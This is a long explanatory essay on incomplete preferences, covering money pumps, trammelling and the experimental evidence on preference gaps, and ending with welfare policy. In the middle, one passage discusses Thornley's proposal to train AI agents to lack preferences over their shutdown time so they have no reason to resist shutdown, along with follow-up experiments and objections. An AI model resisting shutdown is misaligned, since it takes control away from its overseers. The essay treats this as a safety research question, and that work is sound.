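Setting a point takes away the agent's freedom to pick a career when the time comes to choose. The value of this freedom is unclear for an agent that has no preference between the careers. With the point set, the agent may go into law when it would otherwise have picked the clarinet, but it will not regard law as worse. It loses something it cares about only if it values having the choice for its own sake.

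The freedom to change one's mind is different because it concerns a second choice that departs from the first. An agent with a gap can make such a choice even when it has learned nothing new, but an agent with a point can do so only by moving the point, which has the drawback described above.

Room to learn is the easiest of these freedoms to value. Economists study it through choices among menus, in which a person first selects a set of options and later picks one of them. *Closure operators* (2022) gives the example of choosing a career, which may determine where a person can later choose to live. The paper uses two people choosing among menus of x, y and z to explain the *preference for flexibility*, which David Kreps modelled in 1979. Alice ranks x first, y second and z third, and can predict her choice, so she is indifferent between any two menus that contain x. Bob may turn out to share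 her ranking or to put y first. He therefore has a reason to want both x and y on the menu, which no single ranking of the three options can explain.

To calculate the value of flexibility for the two careers, suppose law pays €25,000 and an agent expects to discover that its true point is either €15,000 or €35,000, with equal probability. The figures below give the value of each menu in euros of law salary.

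| Menu | If the point is 15,000 | If the point is 35,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law only | 25,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Clarinet only | 15,000 | 35,000 | 25,000 |
| Both | 25,000 | 35,000 | 30,000 |

Keeping both careers available until it knows more is worth 5,000 euros to this agent. An agent certain that its point is 20,000 would value law alone at 25,000 and would gain nothing from also having the clarinet as an option.

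The agent in the table can benefit from learning without a gap in its preferences. Its preferences are complete, so it can rank all three menus, and it has a plan for each thing it might discover. The figure of 25,000 is its current estimate of what the clarinet is worth. That estimate will change, but the agent does not expect it to change in any particular direction. If the agent expected to find the clarinet worth more on average, it would have reason to raise the estimate now. An exploiter who sold it a law job today therefore could not count on selling it a way out of that job tomorrow. Setting a point interferes with learning only if the agent refuses to revise the point when it gets new evidence.

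This kind of flexibility also has no value when the person has nothing to learn by waiting. *On the aversion to incomplete preferences* (Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde, 2020) points out that in models like Kreps's, the gap in her preferences is temporary, because she expects to have a preference by the time she makes the final choice. If she expects that she still won't be able to compare the options then, she gains nothing by putting off the decision, and she may dislike having to make it at all.

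Their model makes this dislike precise with rules for how a new option changes the value of a menu. In one version, adding an option makes no difference if something already on the menu is better than it. The menu improves if the new option is better than an undominated option, meaning one that nothing else on the menu beats. Otherwise the menu gets worse. If a menu contains only law at 25,000, adding law at 24,000 changes nothing, adding law at 26,000 improves the menu, and adding the clarinet makes it worse. Adding law at 25,000 to a menu with only the clarinet also makes that menu worse.

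A stricter version counts every unranked pair, including pairs of options the person would never choose. A vegetarian who cannot rank chicken against turkey would then prefer a menu with one of them to a menu with both, even though she intends to order the vegetarian meal.

If the agent feels this way about gaps, setting a point is a relief. With the point at 20,000, the agent prefers law at 25,000 to the clarinet, and having the clarinet on the menu is no longer a burden. But Arlegi and colleagues assume that gaps are a psychological burden and work out the consequences, without showing that everyone feels it. An idealised agent with no limits on its reasoning might not be troubled by an unranked pair. For such an agent, neither the value of flexibility nor the burden of indecision gives a strong reason to keep the gap or to close it.

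### Losing freedom one refusal at a time

An agent that keeps its preference gaps needs a rule to protect it from money pumps, and the rule takes away some freedom too. Under Thornley's rule, an agent that has left law at 25,000 for the clarinet must refuse law at 24,000. If offered law at 30,000, it may still choose either career. If it keeps the clarinet, it has turned down a better law job, so the range of salaries that leave it a choice shrinks again.

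| What the agent does | Salaries at which it may still take either career |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5,000 to 40,000 |
| Leaves law at 25,000 for the clarinet | 25,000 to 40,000 |
| Turns down law at 30,000 | 30,000 to 40,000 |
| Turns down law at 39,000 | 39,000 to 40,000 |

By the end, the agent behaves almost exactly like one whose point of indifference lies between 39,000 and 40,000. This is *trammelling*, in which an agent's earlier choices narrow its later ones until it may act as if its preferences were complete. Its preferences have not changed, and it still does not prefer the clarinet to law at 24,000. But someone who saw only its choices from now on would have little evidence of a gap in its preferences.

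How fast the range narrows depends on what the agent turns down. If it had taken law at 30,000 instead of refusing, the lower limit would have stayed at 25,000. But if the agent turns down a clarinet job that comes with a grant of 1,000 euros a year, that single refusal means it may no longer take the clarinet job without the grant. It must then choose law over the clarinet job without the grant at every salary in the original range.

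Even so, this agent loses less freedom than one that sets a point at 20,000. It loses none until it turns something down, and no more after that if no further offers come. After leaving law at 25,000, it can accept or reject an offer of 30,000. The agent with a point at 20,000 would have to accept that offer, and would never have left law at 25,000.

### Would the agent gain by closing its gaps?

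Wentworth and Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that an agent with gaps has a reason to complete its preferences even if nobody exploits it. In their pizza example, the agent is a committee of two people, John and David, who can each veto a swap. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy because he likes anchovy less, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni because he likes pepperoni less. So they stay with mushroom, although they both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

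Before any offers arrive, they could agree that each will give up one veto. The agreement might be unfair to David if chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni were much more common than chances to get anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell therefore have each veto lapse at random, with probabilities set so that the pair ends up with anchovy as often as before. The only overall change is that they sometimes get pepperoni where they would have had mushroom.

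The same method works for the careers. Suppose there are 300 copies of an agent that trades only for something it strictly prefers. A hundred have law at 25,000 and can swap it for the clarinet, and 200 play the clarinet and can swap it for law at 26,000. None of them trades. Now suppose each had adopted a preference for the clarinet over law at 25,000 and, with a probability of one half, a preference for law at 26,000 over the clarinet. On average, 100 would switch from law to the clarinet and 100 from the clarinet to law at 26,000. There would still be 200 clarinettists, and the 100 lawyers would each earn 1,000 euros a year more.

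Wentworth and Lorell conclude that gaps of this kind are unstable. As long as the agent fits the small-improvement pattern, some randomised agreement would improve its prospects by its original preferences. The agent stops making such agreements only when the pattern is gone, and it then acts as if it maximised a utility function. They present the argument as a sketch and identify several weak points. Their committee ignores future offers when it trades but considers them when it makes the agreement, which is odd. The members also need to agree on how likely each offer is, or there may be no probabilities for the randomised agreement that both would accept.

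In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen replied that the argument depends on how the committee chooses. The committee trades only for something it strictly prefers and looks only one step ahead. An agent that follows Petersen's rule, however, will leave law at 25,000 for the clarinet if it can see that the switch leads to a raise, and its preferences remain incomplete.

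His reply also works for the 300 copies. An agent that does not know which copy it will be can compare whole plans. It prefers the plan in which the copies swap jobs to the plan in which they all refuse, because swapping replaces a one-in-three chance of law at 25,000 with the same chance of law at 26,000. It can choose this plan without adopting any new preferences, but it will make exactly the same swaps as an agent that had adopted them, which raises the question of what difference the gaps in its preferences still make.

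### Where the narrowing stops

Petersen's answer depends on his definition of trammelling, under which it happens only when repeated choice shrinks the set of options that the agent's preferences and rule permit. Whether this happens depends on what the agent knows about the choices ahead.

Petersen argues that no trammelling occurs if the agent knows which choices are coming, or at least assigns probabilities to them. The agent starts by choosing a plan that covers every later choice. For example, it might plan to leave law at 25,000 for the clarinet and then to refuse law at 24,000. When it refuses the second offer, it is carrying out that plan, and the set of plans that were acceptable at the start stays the same. Petersen, who wrote this part with Eric Chen, notes that it rests on a conceptual argument, not a formal result.

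He does have formal results for an agent that thinks it has reached its last choice and then discovers there are more. If the new choices involve only the jobs it already knew about, no trammelling occurs. An agent that expected to settle in either law at 25,000 or the clarinet may still end up in either, however many extra opportunities to switch it finds.

Trammelling can occur when new jobs appear. Suppose the agent leaves a law job at 25,000 to play the clarinet, believing it has no further choice to make, and a firm then offers it a law job at 24,000. Petersen extends his rule so that the agent never picks an option worse than one it knew it could have had earlier. The agent must now keep the clarinet, although it has a preferential gap between the clarinet and the new offer and had made no plan that settled the choice.

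Petersen then proves a limit on how much freedom the agent can lose. He divides the options into *comparability classes*, so that the agent can rank any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. However many new choices appear, the agent's rule never settles the choice between the best options in the different classes. With two classes, the agent can still pick freely between at least two options, and with ten classes, among at least ten.

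The limit requires comparability to be transitive, and the full law example does not meet this condition. The agent can rank the clarinet against law at 50,000, and law at 50,000 against law at 25,000, but it cannot rank the clarinet against law at 25,000. The theorem applies if every offer falls inside the range where the agent cannot rank law against the clarinet. All the law jobs then form one class and all the clarinet jobs another, and the agent always keeps the freedom to choose between the best law job and the best clarinet job.

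The theorem guarantees that some choices would be open to the agent if they arose, but this is less reassuring than it sounds because the agent may never face one. For example, the agent that turned down law at 39,000 is still free to choose between law at 39,000 and the clarinet, but nobody may ever offer it law at 39,000 again.

### Does the narrowing happen at the first choice?

Wentworth replied in the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that the rule "frontloads all the trammelling". As he understands it, the agent somehow picks one of its acceptable plans at the start, then acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. He argues that calling the other plans permissible does not help if the agent will never follow them. He compares this to saying that, because nobody knows in advance which complete ordering an agent will end up with, its preferences are not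 becoming complete.

Wentworth cares about what the agent does because the dispute began with a design for AI systems. Thornley proposed training AI agents to have no preference between earlier and later shutdown, so that they have no reason to resist it. He made the proposal in a contest entry that he later developed into *The Shutdown Problem* (2024). The lack of preference has to be a gap, because an indifferent agent would start to care about the timing as soon as one outcome improved slightly. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) argues that money pumps give such agents no reason to complete their preferences in advance, since developers can train them to make a plan and keep to it. He adds that their preferences will be complete once they are in use, because they will then choose only among gambles that give some chance to each of the same possible shutdown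 times. Thornley et al. report the first experiment in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*. They trained simple agents in a grid world to vary their shutdown time at random while still pursuing their goals well. Cullen and colleagues extended the training to neural networks in 2026. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that this neutrality makes agents less useful. If pressing a button gives an agent more time to collect coins, a neutral agent presses it only about half the time, however many coins the extra time would bring.

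Petersen replies to Wentworth that one choice reveals very little. An agent that chooses the clarinet over law at 26,000 may choose law the next time, so an observer who inferred a preference or exact indifference from the first choice could wrongly predict later ones.

He supports this with a sequence of two choices, which we can adapt to two decades of work. In the first decade, the agent can have law at 25,000 or the clarinet with a grant of 1,000. In the second, it can have law at 26,000 or the clarinet without the grant. We assume the agent does not care about the order of the jobs, and that improving either job always improves the whole working life.

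The agent can rule out one of the four possible lives at once. Law at 25,000 followed by the plain clarinet is worse than the clarinet with the grant followed by law at 26,000, because the second life contains a better version of each job. The other three remain open:

- law in both decades;
- the clarinet with the grant, then law;
- the clarinet in both decades.

No complete ordering that evaluates the jobs separately could leave all three lives open. To be indifferent between the first two lives, the agent would have to rank law at 25,000 equal to the clarinet with the grant. To be indifferent between the last two, it would have to rank law at 26,000 equal to the plain clarinet. Since it prefers the higher law salary, it would then have to prefer the plain clarinet to the clarinet with the grant. This supports Petersen, because anyone who wants to predict everything the agent might do has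 to take the gaps in its preferences into account.

But each of the three lives, taken alone, fits some complete ordering. If the grant is worth 1,000 euros of law salary, an agent with a point below 24,000 would work in law throughout. One with a point between 24,000 and 26,000 would play the clarinet and then move to law, and one with a point above 26,000 would play the clarinet throughout. An observer who sees only the life the agent actually leads has no reason to think the agent ever had a gap. This supports Wentworth. Another commenter went further, concluding that if a complete agent could have behaved the same way, one might as well build the complete agent.

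Wentworth later restated his question in terms of *revealed preferences*, which an observer could infer from how an agent behaves across many possible situations. He asked whether a capable agent using Petersen's rule would still have a gap in its revealed preferences. Petersen thought his results were grounds for optimism but said he had not yet worked out how his rule would combine with the rest of Thornley's design.

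An idealised agent knows every choice ahead of it, so the disagreement matters less for it than the width of the original range suggests. If it keeps its gap, it picks one of the three lives at the start and follows it. If it sets a point of indifference, it can choose a point that leads to any of the three. It has the same lives to choose from either way, at least where the order of the jobs does not matter and it evaluates each job separately. The two agents differ when an unforeseen offer comes, because the agent with a point already has an answer, while the agent with a gap can still choose within whatever range its earlier refusals have left.

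## Are precise preferences worth their cost for ordinary people?

An idealised agent can complete its preferences without effort because its reasoning has no limits, but people need time and attention to do so. Whether they should depends on how many gaps their preferences have, how much effort it takes to close them, and how much harm the gaps do.

### How often people cannot rank two options

Most choice experiments cannot detect a gap in someone's preferences, because subjects have to pick something. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, let people decline. They recruited 639 subjects online and showed each one 50 pairs of gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day, three days later, would be a verb. One gamble, for example, paid $2 if the word was a verb and $14 if it was not. Subjects could rank either gamble higher, rank the two equally, or say they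 did not know how they ranked them.

It is hard to reward "I don't know" answers properly. If they lead to a random gamble, some subjects will give them because they like leaving things to chance. The researchers instead told subjects that an algorithm would learn their tastes from their rankings and then choose between two other gambles for them. The algorithm left out every pair marked "I don't know", so subjects had a reason to rank the pairs they could and skip the rest. Subjects knew little about how the algorithm worked, so the design could not guarantee honest answers. But in a separate round with ordinary payments, where they had to choose, subjects picked the gamble they had ranked higher 86 per cent of the time.

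Thirty-nine per cent of subjects answered "I don't know" at least once. Those subjects gave that answer for an average of only 3.3 of the 50 pairs, and it made up about 3 per cent of all responses.

Subjects seem to have distinguished gaps from indifference. When the two gambles were identical, 93 per cent ranked them the same and fewer than 1 per cent said they didn't know. Nielsen and Rigotti hid some payouts from 200 new subjects and wrote others as awkward sums, and 76 per cent now reported a gap at least once. Subjects also tended to report indifference between similar gambles and gaps between gambles with very different payouts.

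None of this shows that the gaps would persist if one option were made slightly better, as they must by definition. In the closest check, some subjects could not rank two gambles but did have a preference once one of them paid more. They preferred the improved gamble 87 per cent of the time. The figure was 89 per cent for pairs that subjects had ranked as equal, so the check does not distinguish being unable to rank two gambles from ranking them equally.

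Not knowing the odds explains few of the gaps. Among subjects who were sure how likely a verb was, 36 per cent reported a gap, compared with 43 per cent of those who were unsure. When the researchers gave other subjects exact odds, 37 per cent still reported one. Most of the gaps therefore seem to come from unsettled tastes for risk.

Nielsen and Rigotti also count hidden gaps. A subject who ranks one gamble higher and then picks the other when forced to choose may have had no settled preference. If every such reversal reveals a gap, 98 per cent of subjects have at least one. But random slips could account for much of that figure, since someone who slips on 6 per cent of 50 questions has a 95 per cent chance of at least one reversal. Better evidence for gaps is that reversals were most common on the questions where other subjects most often said they didn't know, with correlations of about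 0.8. Difficult questions could produce both slips and gaps, though, so the true proportion of subjects with gaps is probably between 39 and 98 per cent.

Results from other methods vary just as widely. About 10 per cent of subjects were undecided in the 1980s experiments that Nielsen and Rigotti review, compared with 87 per cent in a 2015 experiment by Cubitt and colleagues. Cubitt's subjects chose between a gamble and a sum of money that rose from row to row, much like the lawyer's salary, and could mark the rows where they were unsure. They then had to name a single switching point within that range. Evidently, people can name a point of indifference when asked, but many don't think it fully describes their preferences. However, only the switching point affected their pay, so they had no financial reason to report the range carefully.

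### Do people choose more consistently when they can decline?

If forced choices hide gaps in people's preferences, people should contradict themselves less when they can put off a choice. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues tested this in two laboratory experiments with 161 and 121 subjects (*Choice, deferral, and consistency*, 2022). Each subject saw 26 menus of two to five headsets with similar prices but different strengths. One group had to choose from every menu, while the other could answer "I'm not choosing now".

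One subject in four won a headset from a randomly selected menu. In the first experiment, subjects started with 7 pounds. Winners who had put off the choice from that menu paid 1 pound to make it at the end, and winners who changed an earlier choice paid 4 pounds. They could try on the headsets before deciding. In the second experiment, subjects could not try on the headsets, and putting off a choice cost 50 pence. About a third of those who could put off a choice did so at least once.

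The researchers counted subjects as consistent if their choices contained no cycles or reversals, such as picking headset X over Y from one menu and Y over X from another.

| Consistent subjects, both experiments together | Forced to choose | Free to defer |
|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 57% | 71% |
| All subjects, minus the rate expected by chance | 57% | 61% |
| Most decisive third | 70% | 72% |
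| Most indecisive third | 47% | 78% |

The 14-percentage-point difference is statistically significant only when the two experiments are pooled. It shrinks to four points after correcting for chance, because people who make fewer choices have fewer opportunities to contradict themselves. A third experiment, which used money lotteries instead of headsets, found no significant overall difference.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues also gave subjects a questionnaire about decisiveness, with statements such as "I delay deciding". Decisive people contradicted themselves about as often whether or not they were forced to choose, but indecisive people did so far more often when forced. This is the expected result if indecisive people have more gaps in their preferences and fill them differently each time.

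Practice seems to make people's choices more consistent. Among subjects who had to choose every time, the odds of an inconsistent choice fell by about 5 per cent with each new menu, although they received no new information about the headsets. People may settle their preferences partly by having to act on them, or they may just remember their earlier choices and repeat them.

### Which model fits?

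A person who always chooses something might have complete preferences, or might have incomplete ones and pick any option that no other option beats. To distinguish these cases, Gerasimou let subjects choose several options from one menu in *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* (2021). His analysis covers 273 people, each of whom saw 50 menus made from six pairs of gift cards. On each menu, 138 people had to choose at least one pair, while the other 135 could defer for a small fee.

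He compared each person's choices with three models. In the first, people have complete preferences and choose whatever they rank highest. In the second, their preferences have gaps, and they choose every option that nothing on the menu beats. In the third, their preferences also have gaps, but they choose only if some option is at least as good as all the others, and otherwise defer. For each model, he found the preference ordering that required changing the fewest of the person's 50 decisions, and he counted the model as a reasonable fit if ten or fewer changes were enough. All of his simulated random choosers needed at least 18 changes.

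| Best-fitting model | Forced to choose | Free to defer |
|---|---|---|
| Complete preferences | 46% | 24% |
| Gaps, choosing anything unbeaten | 9% | 5% |
| Gaps, deferring when nothing is best | 0% | 28% |
| None of the three | 45% | 42% |

Complete preferences fit about a third of all subjects, and incomplete preferences fit about a fifth. Gerasimou resolved ties in favour of complete preferences, so the second figure is if anything too low. But among subjects who could defer choosing, incomplete preferences fit more often than complete ones. Incomplete preferences would have seemed rare from the forced choices alone.

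The bottom row of the table shows that more than four subjects in ten fit none of the models, even with ten exceptions allowed, which is a problem for both sides. Only 15 of the 273 subjects fit a model perfectly. Some of the others may have chosen anything they found good enough, or may have liked leaving the result to chance. Gaps in preferences are therefore only one way ordinary people fall short of the standard theory, and closing them would not by itself make most people's choices orderly.

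### What precision costs

A person with 100 options has 4,950 pairs to rank. Nielsen and Rigotti's subjects took about nine seconds to state a strict preference between two gambles, and comparing every pair at that speed would take over twelve hours. With transitive preferences, most of these comparisons are unnecessary because their results follow from others. A standard sorting method, which merges short ranked lists into longer ones, needs at most 573 comparisons for 100 options, or about an hour and a half at the same speed.

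Comparing two careers takes more than nine seconds. The shortcut also fails where a person most needs it, because being unable to rank two options is not transitive. Someone who can't rank law against the clarinet, or the clarinet against teaching, can't infer from this how law compares with teaching. Placing a new option in a finished ranking of 100 takes at most seven comparisons, but if the person can't rank it against the middle option, they don't know which half to search next.

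All this overstates the demand if, as Gustafsson holds, a person needs only a calculator-like method for ranking options when asked. Such a method removes most of the effort. Someone who compares jobs by pay, commute, security and interest needs only three rates of exchange to score any number of jobs, provided that the rates are constant. Setting those rates takes little work if any rate within the open range will do. Still, people do not always meet even this weaker demand. The subjects who answered "I don't know" did not rank the two gambles, even though they had both in front of them and had been asked to rank them.

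Complete preferences may also make later choices faster. Mandler (2015), in *Rational agents are the quickest*, considers an agent who compares two options by going through a list of criteria until one ranks them. There is a limit on how finely each criterion can discriminate. He proves that, whatever the limit, complete and transitive preferences can be produced by a "quick" list, one with the fewest criteria possible. For any other preferences, there is some limit at which no quick list will produce them.

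Suppose someone ranks jobs by asking whether each pays over 30,000 euros, then whether it involves music, then whether the commute is short. These three questions sort jobs into eight ranked groups, and seven could separate up to 128 jobs. In related work, Mandler finds that yes-or-no criteria are the most efficient kind, even though an agent needs more of them than finer ones, and that they lead to choices that maximise complete and transitive preferences.

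However, the ranking in this example is poor, because it puts a dull job with a long commute and a salary of 30,001 euros above a musical job around the corner that pays 29,999. A quick list saves effort each time the person chooses, but they still have to find criteria that reflect what they care about. Mandler's result therefore helps someone who already has complete preferences more than someone deciding whether to form them.

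Longer thought does not reliably produce precision either. Gerasimou found that slower subjects were less consistent, with a correlation of about 0.4 between average response time and the number of choices that did not fit a complete ordering. This does not prove that deliberation does harm, since some people may be both faster and more consistent than others. *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2018) offers a different explanation. In its model, thinking has a constant cost per unit of time, and an agent who chooses to decide quickly is more likely to be right. A large difference in value tends to become clear early, while a long deliberation suggests that the options are close in value, in which case the agent loses little by stopping. Law and the clarinet are not close in that sense, since a raise of 10,000 euros may leave the person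 just as undecided, but further thought may be just as unproductive.

Precision can also create false confidence. A finished ranking looks the same whether its author was sure of each step or guessed half of them, and ordinary people, unlike idealised agents, can forget which numbers they guessed. Someone who sets a point of indifference at 20,000 euros just to reach a decision may later remember it as a discovery about themselves and turn down a chance to try the other career because they think they know the answer.

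Finally, precise preferences constrain later choices, as well as removing the freedom to pick either career. A person who fixes a rate between money and music to make one decision has to use it in others, such as whether to work on a rehearsal evening or how much to spend on an instrument. If the rate was arbitrary, those decisions will be arbitrary too.

### How much harm do gaps do?

Precise preferences protect people from money pumps, but Gustafsson does not claim that this benefit outweighs the drawbacks. He holds that the likelihood of meeting a money pump is irrelevant, because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on their situation. That is reasonable as a claim about rationality, but someone deciding whether to form precise preferences about how to spend a weekend needs to know how likely a money pump is.

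Suppose a person needs 20 hours of thought to settle the rate between law and music, and values each hour at 20 euros. Precision then costs 400 euros. If its only benefit is to prevent a single loss of 1,000 euros, it is worthwhile only if that loss is more than 40 per cent likely. For most people the loss is far less likely, because an exploiter would have to know roughly where the gap in their preferences lies, control a series of job offers, and find someone willing to change profession twice for nothing. Thornley's rule also protects against this loss with less effort.

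People with gaps in their preferences may be hard to exploit anyway. Mandler (2025), in *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local*, argues that they have no exact marginal value for a good and will give up a unit of it only for a large amount of something else. A clarinettist with such gaps would move to law only for a salary above 40,000 euros, and a lawyer with such gaps would leave law only if the pay fell below 5,000. Neither would make the first trade in a money pump. They behave much as Wentworth's rule recommends, and they miss out on gains in the same way.

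Missed gains are probably the more common problem. Costa-Gomes and colleagues repeat a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who went to buy an encyclopedia, found two attractive ones, could not decide between them and went home with neither. He would happily have bought either if it had been the only one in the shop. The gap in his preferences left him without an encyclopedia, but he could have avoided that by tossing a coin, without working out a precise rate of exchange between their merits.

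Precise preferences are more useful to people who make similar trades often, especially with someone better informed. A supermarket buyer, or a freelancer who prices a new job every week, can use the same exact trade-offs in hundreds of decisions, which justifies the effort of working them out. Wavering would also cost them money each time. Moving house is an intermediate case. Thoma imagines an estate agent who charges a fee whenever a client changes their mind between two flats. A client who keeps paying the fee has a good reason to settle on one flat, but doesn't need to make the rest of their preferences precise. For a choice made once or twice in a lifetime, such as a career, working out a full set of exact trade-offs is rarely worth the trouble.

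### The precision fallacy

Economists who advise governments often need to know what would make people better off. Traditionally, they infer this from what people choose, to avoid imposing anyone else's idea of a good life. This works if choices fit a stable, complete and transitive ordering. When they do not, many behavioural economists use what critics call *preference purification*. These economists attribute to people the orderly preferences they would have if rational, measure welfare by those preferences, and treat choices that depart from them as mistakes.

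Thoma argues that this method rests on a "precision fallacy". Even if people ought to have precise preferences, it does not follow that economists can measure their welfare as if they already had them. Until a person settles on one precise ordering, there may be no exact fact about what is best by their own standards.

Suppose a city closes its orchestra and finds each clarinettist a law job that pays 25,000 euros a year. A clarinettist who would be indifferent between the two jobs if the law job paid 20,000 gains the equivalent of 5,000 euros a year, while one who would be indifferent at 30,000 loses 5,000. If a clarinettist's preferences don't settle how the two jobs compare at any law salary from 5,000 to 40,000, an economist who reports either figure has made it up, even if the theory of rationality behind it is sound.

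Waiting for people to set their own points might not help. Thoma notes that if someone picks an ordering only so that they can choose, one could argue that their welfare is still imprecise. The clarinettist who picks 20,000 has given the economist a number that doesn't measure how much the music was worth.

One defence of purification is that everyone has an orderly set of underlying preferences, which haste and bias distort. Thoma accepts that someone with independent grounds for believing this would not be committing the fallacy. But she finds it implausible, since it implies that a person who wavers between two flats must at some point be acting against their better judgement. The experiments also count against it, at least as a general claim. Subjects had nothing to gain by hiding a preference from the algorithm, and many still reported that they had none.

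How well forced choices reveal people's preferences depends on the decision. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that they are a fairly good guide in simple gambles, where gaps in preference appear in about 3 per cent of comparisons. An economist who ignores those gaps will make only small errors. But gaps became much more common when the researchers made the gambles complicated, and choices about housing, health care and careers are more complicated than any gamble in the study.

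### Correcting people's mistakes

A policy built on overly precise measures of preferences will sometimes correct people who have made no mistake. If someone's attitudes don't settle which of two flats is better, and moving between them costs nothing, then switching back and forth does them no harm. But an official who has decided that they "really" prefer the first flat will want to keep them there. Even a gentle intervention would interfere a little with their autonomy, without benefiting them. It would not make them more rational either, since such policies usually target particular choices, such as buying sweets at the checkout, and leave people's other preferences unchanged.

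Somebody also has to choose the precise version of a person's preferences, and Thoma suspects that analysts tend to choose the one they approve of. Advocates of "nudges", which steer people without removing any options, often assume that consumers truly prefer the healthier food. Some methods for correcting bias in risky choices assume that people who thought clearly would be neutral about risk. A government that favours health when people's own attitudes don't settle the choice is acting on its own values, and though health may be a good aim for public policy, the government should not describe this as helping people get what they want.

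She sees two honest alternatives. The first is for economists to use an incomplete measure. In a framework by Bernheim and Rangel, one option is better for a person only if the person chooses it consistently across contexts, leaving aside choices that rest on an identifiable error such as a false belief. Where choices vary without any such error, the framework does not rank the options. It supports fewer interventions but still some, for example on the default settings of pension plans. The second is for a government to keep a precise measure and openly fill the gaps with public values, subject to democratic control.

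Policymakers also need to know whether someone who has no preference is indifferent or has a gap in their preferences. In Gerasimou's example, three residents vote on whether their community should plant trees or build a playground. One prefers the trees and the other two are indifferent. If everyone must name one project, the two indifferent residents may both say "playground" and outvote the only person who cares. Letting them name both projects solves the problem. If the two have gaps instead, it may be better to delay the vote and give them more information. More information helps only if the gaps come from ignorance, and Nielsen and Rigotti warn that information campaigns are wasted on people whose tastes are unsettled.

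Promoting an option can even reduce the number of people who choose it. Beresteanu and Rigotti (2021) show in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences* that making an option more attractive always increases the share of people who choose it if everyone has complete preferences, but need not do so if some people have gaps in their preferences. Suppose that 20 of 100 graduates prefer law, 20 prefer music and 60 have a gap between the two, and that 40 of those 60 pick law. Law then gets 60 graduates. A recruitment campaign persuades ten of those with a gap to prefer law, which leaves 50 who could pick either. If only 20 of them pick law this time, its total falls to 50. This result is consistent with the graduates' preferences, even though the campaign improved every graduate's opinion of law.

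Beresteanu and Rigotti apply their method to two 2018 races for the Ohio Supreme Court. The ballot did not show the candidates' parties, and more than a fifth of the people who turned out in the county they studied skipped these races. The order of the names changed from one precinct to the next. Since the order should not affect whom a voter prefers, any effect it has on vote shares suggests that some voters had no ranking of the candidates. This was probably because they knew little about the candidates, and a leaflet could help with that. It could do much less for a graduate who knows both careers well and still cannot rank them.
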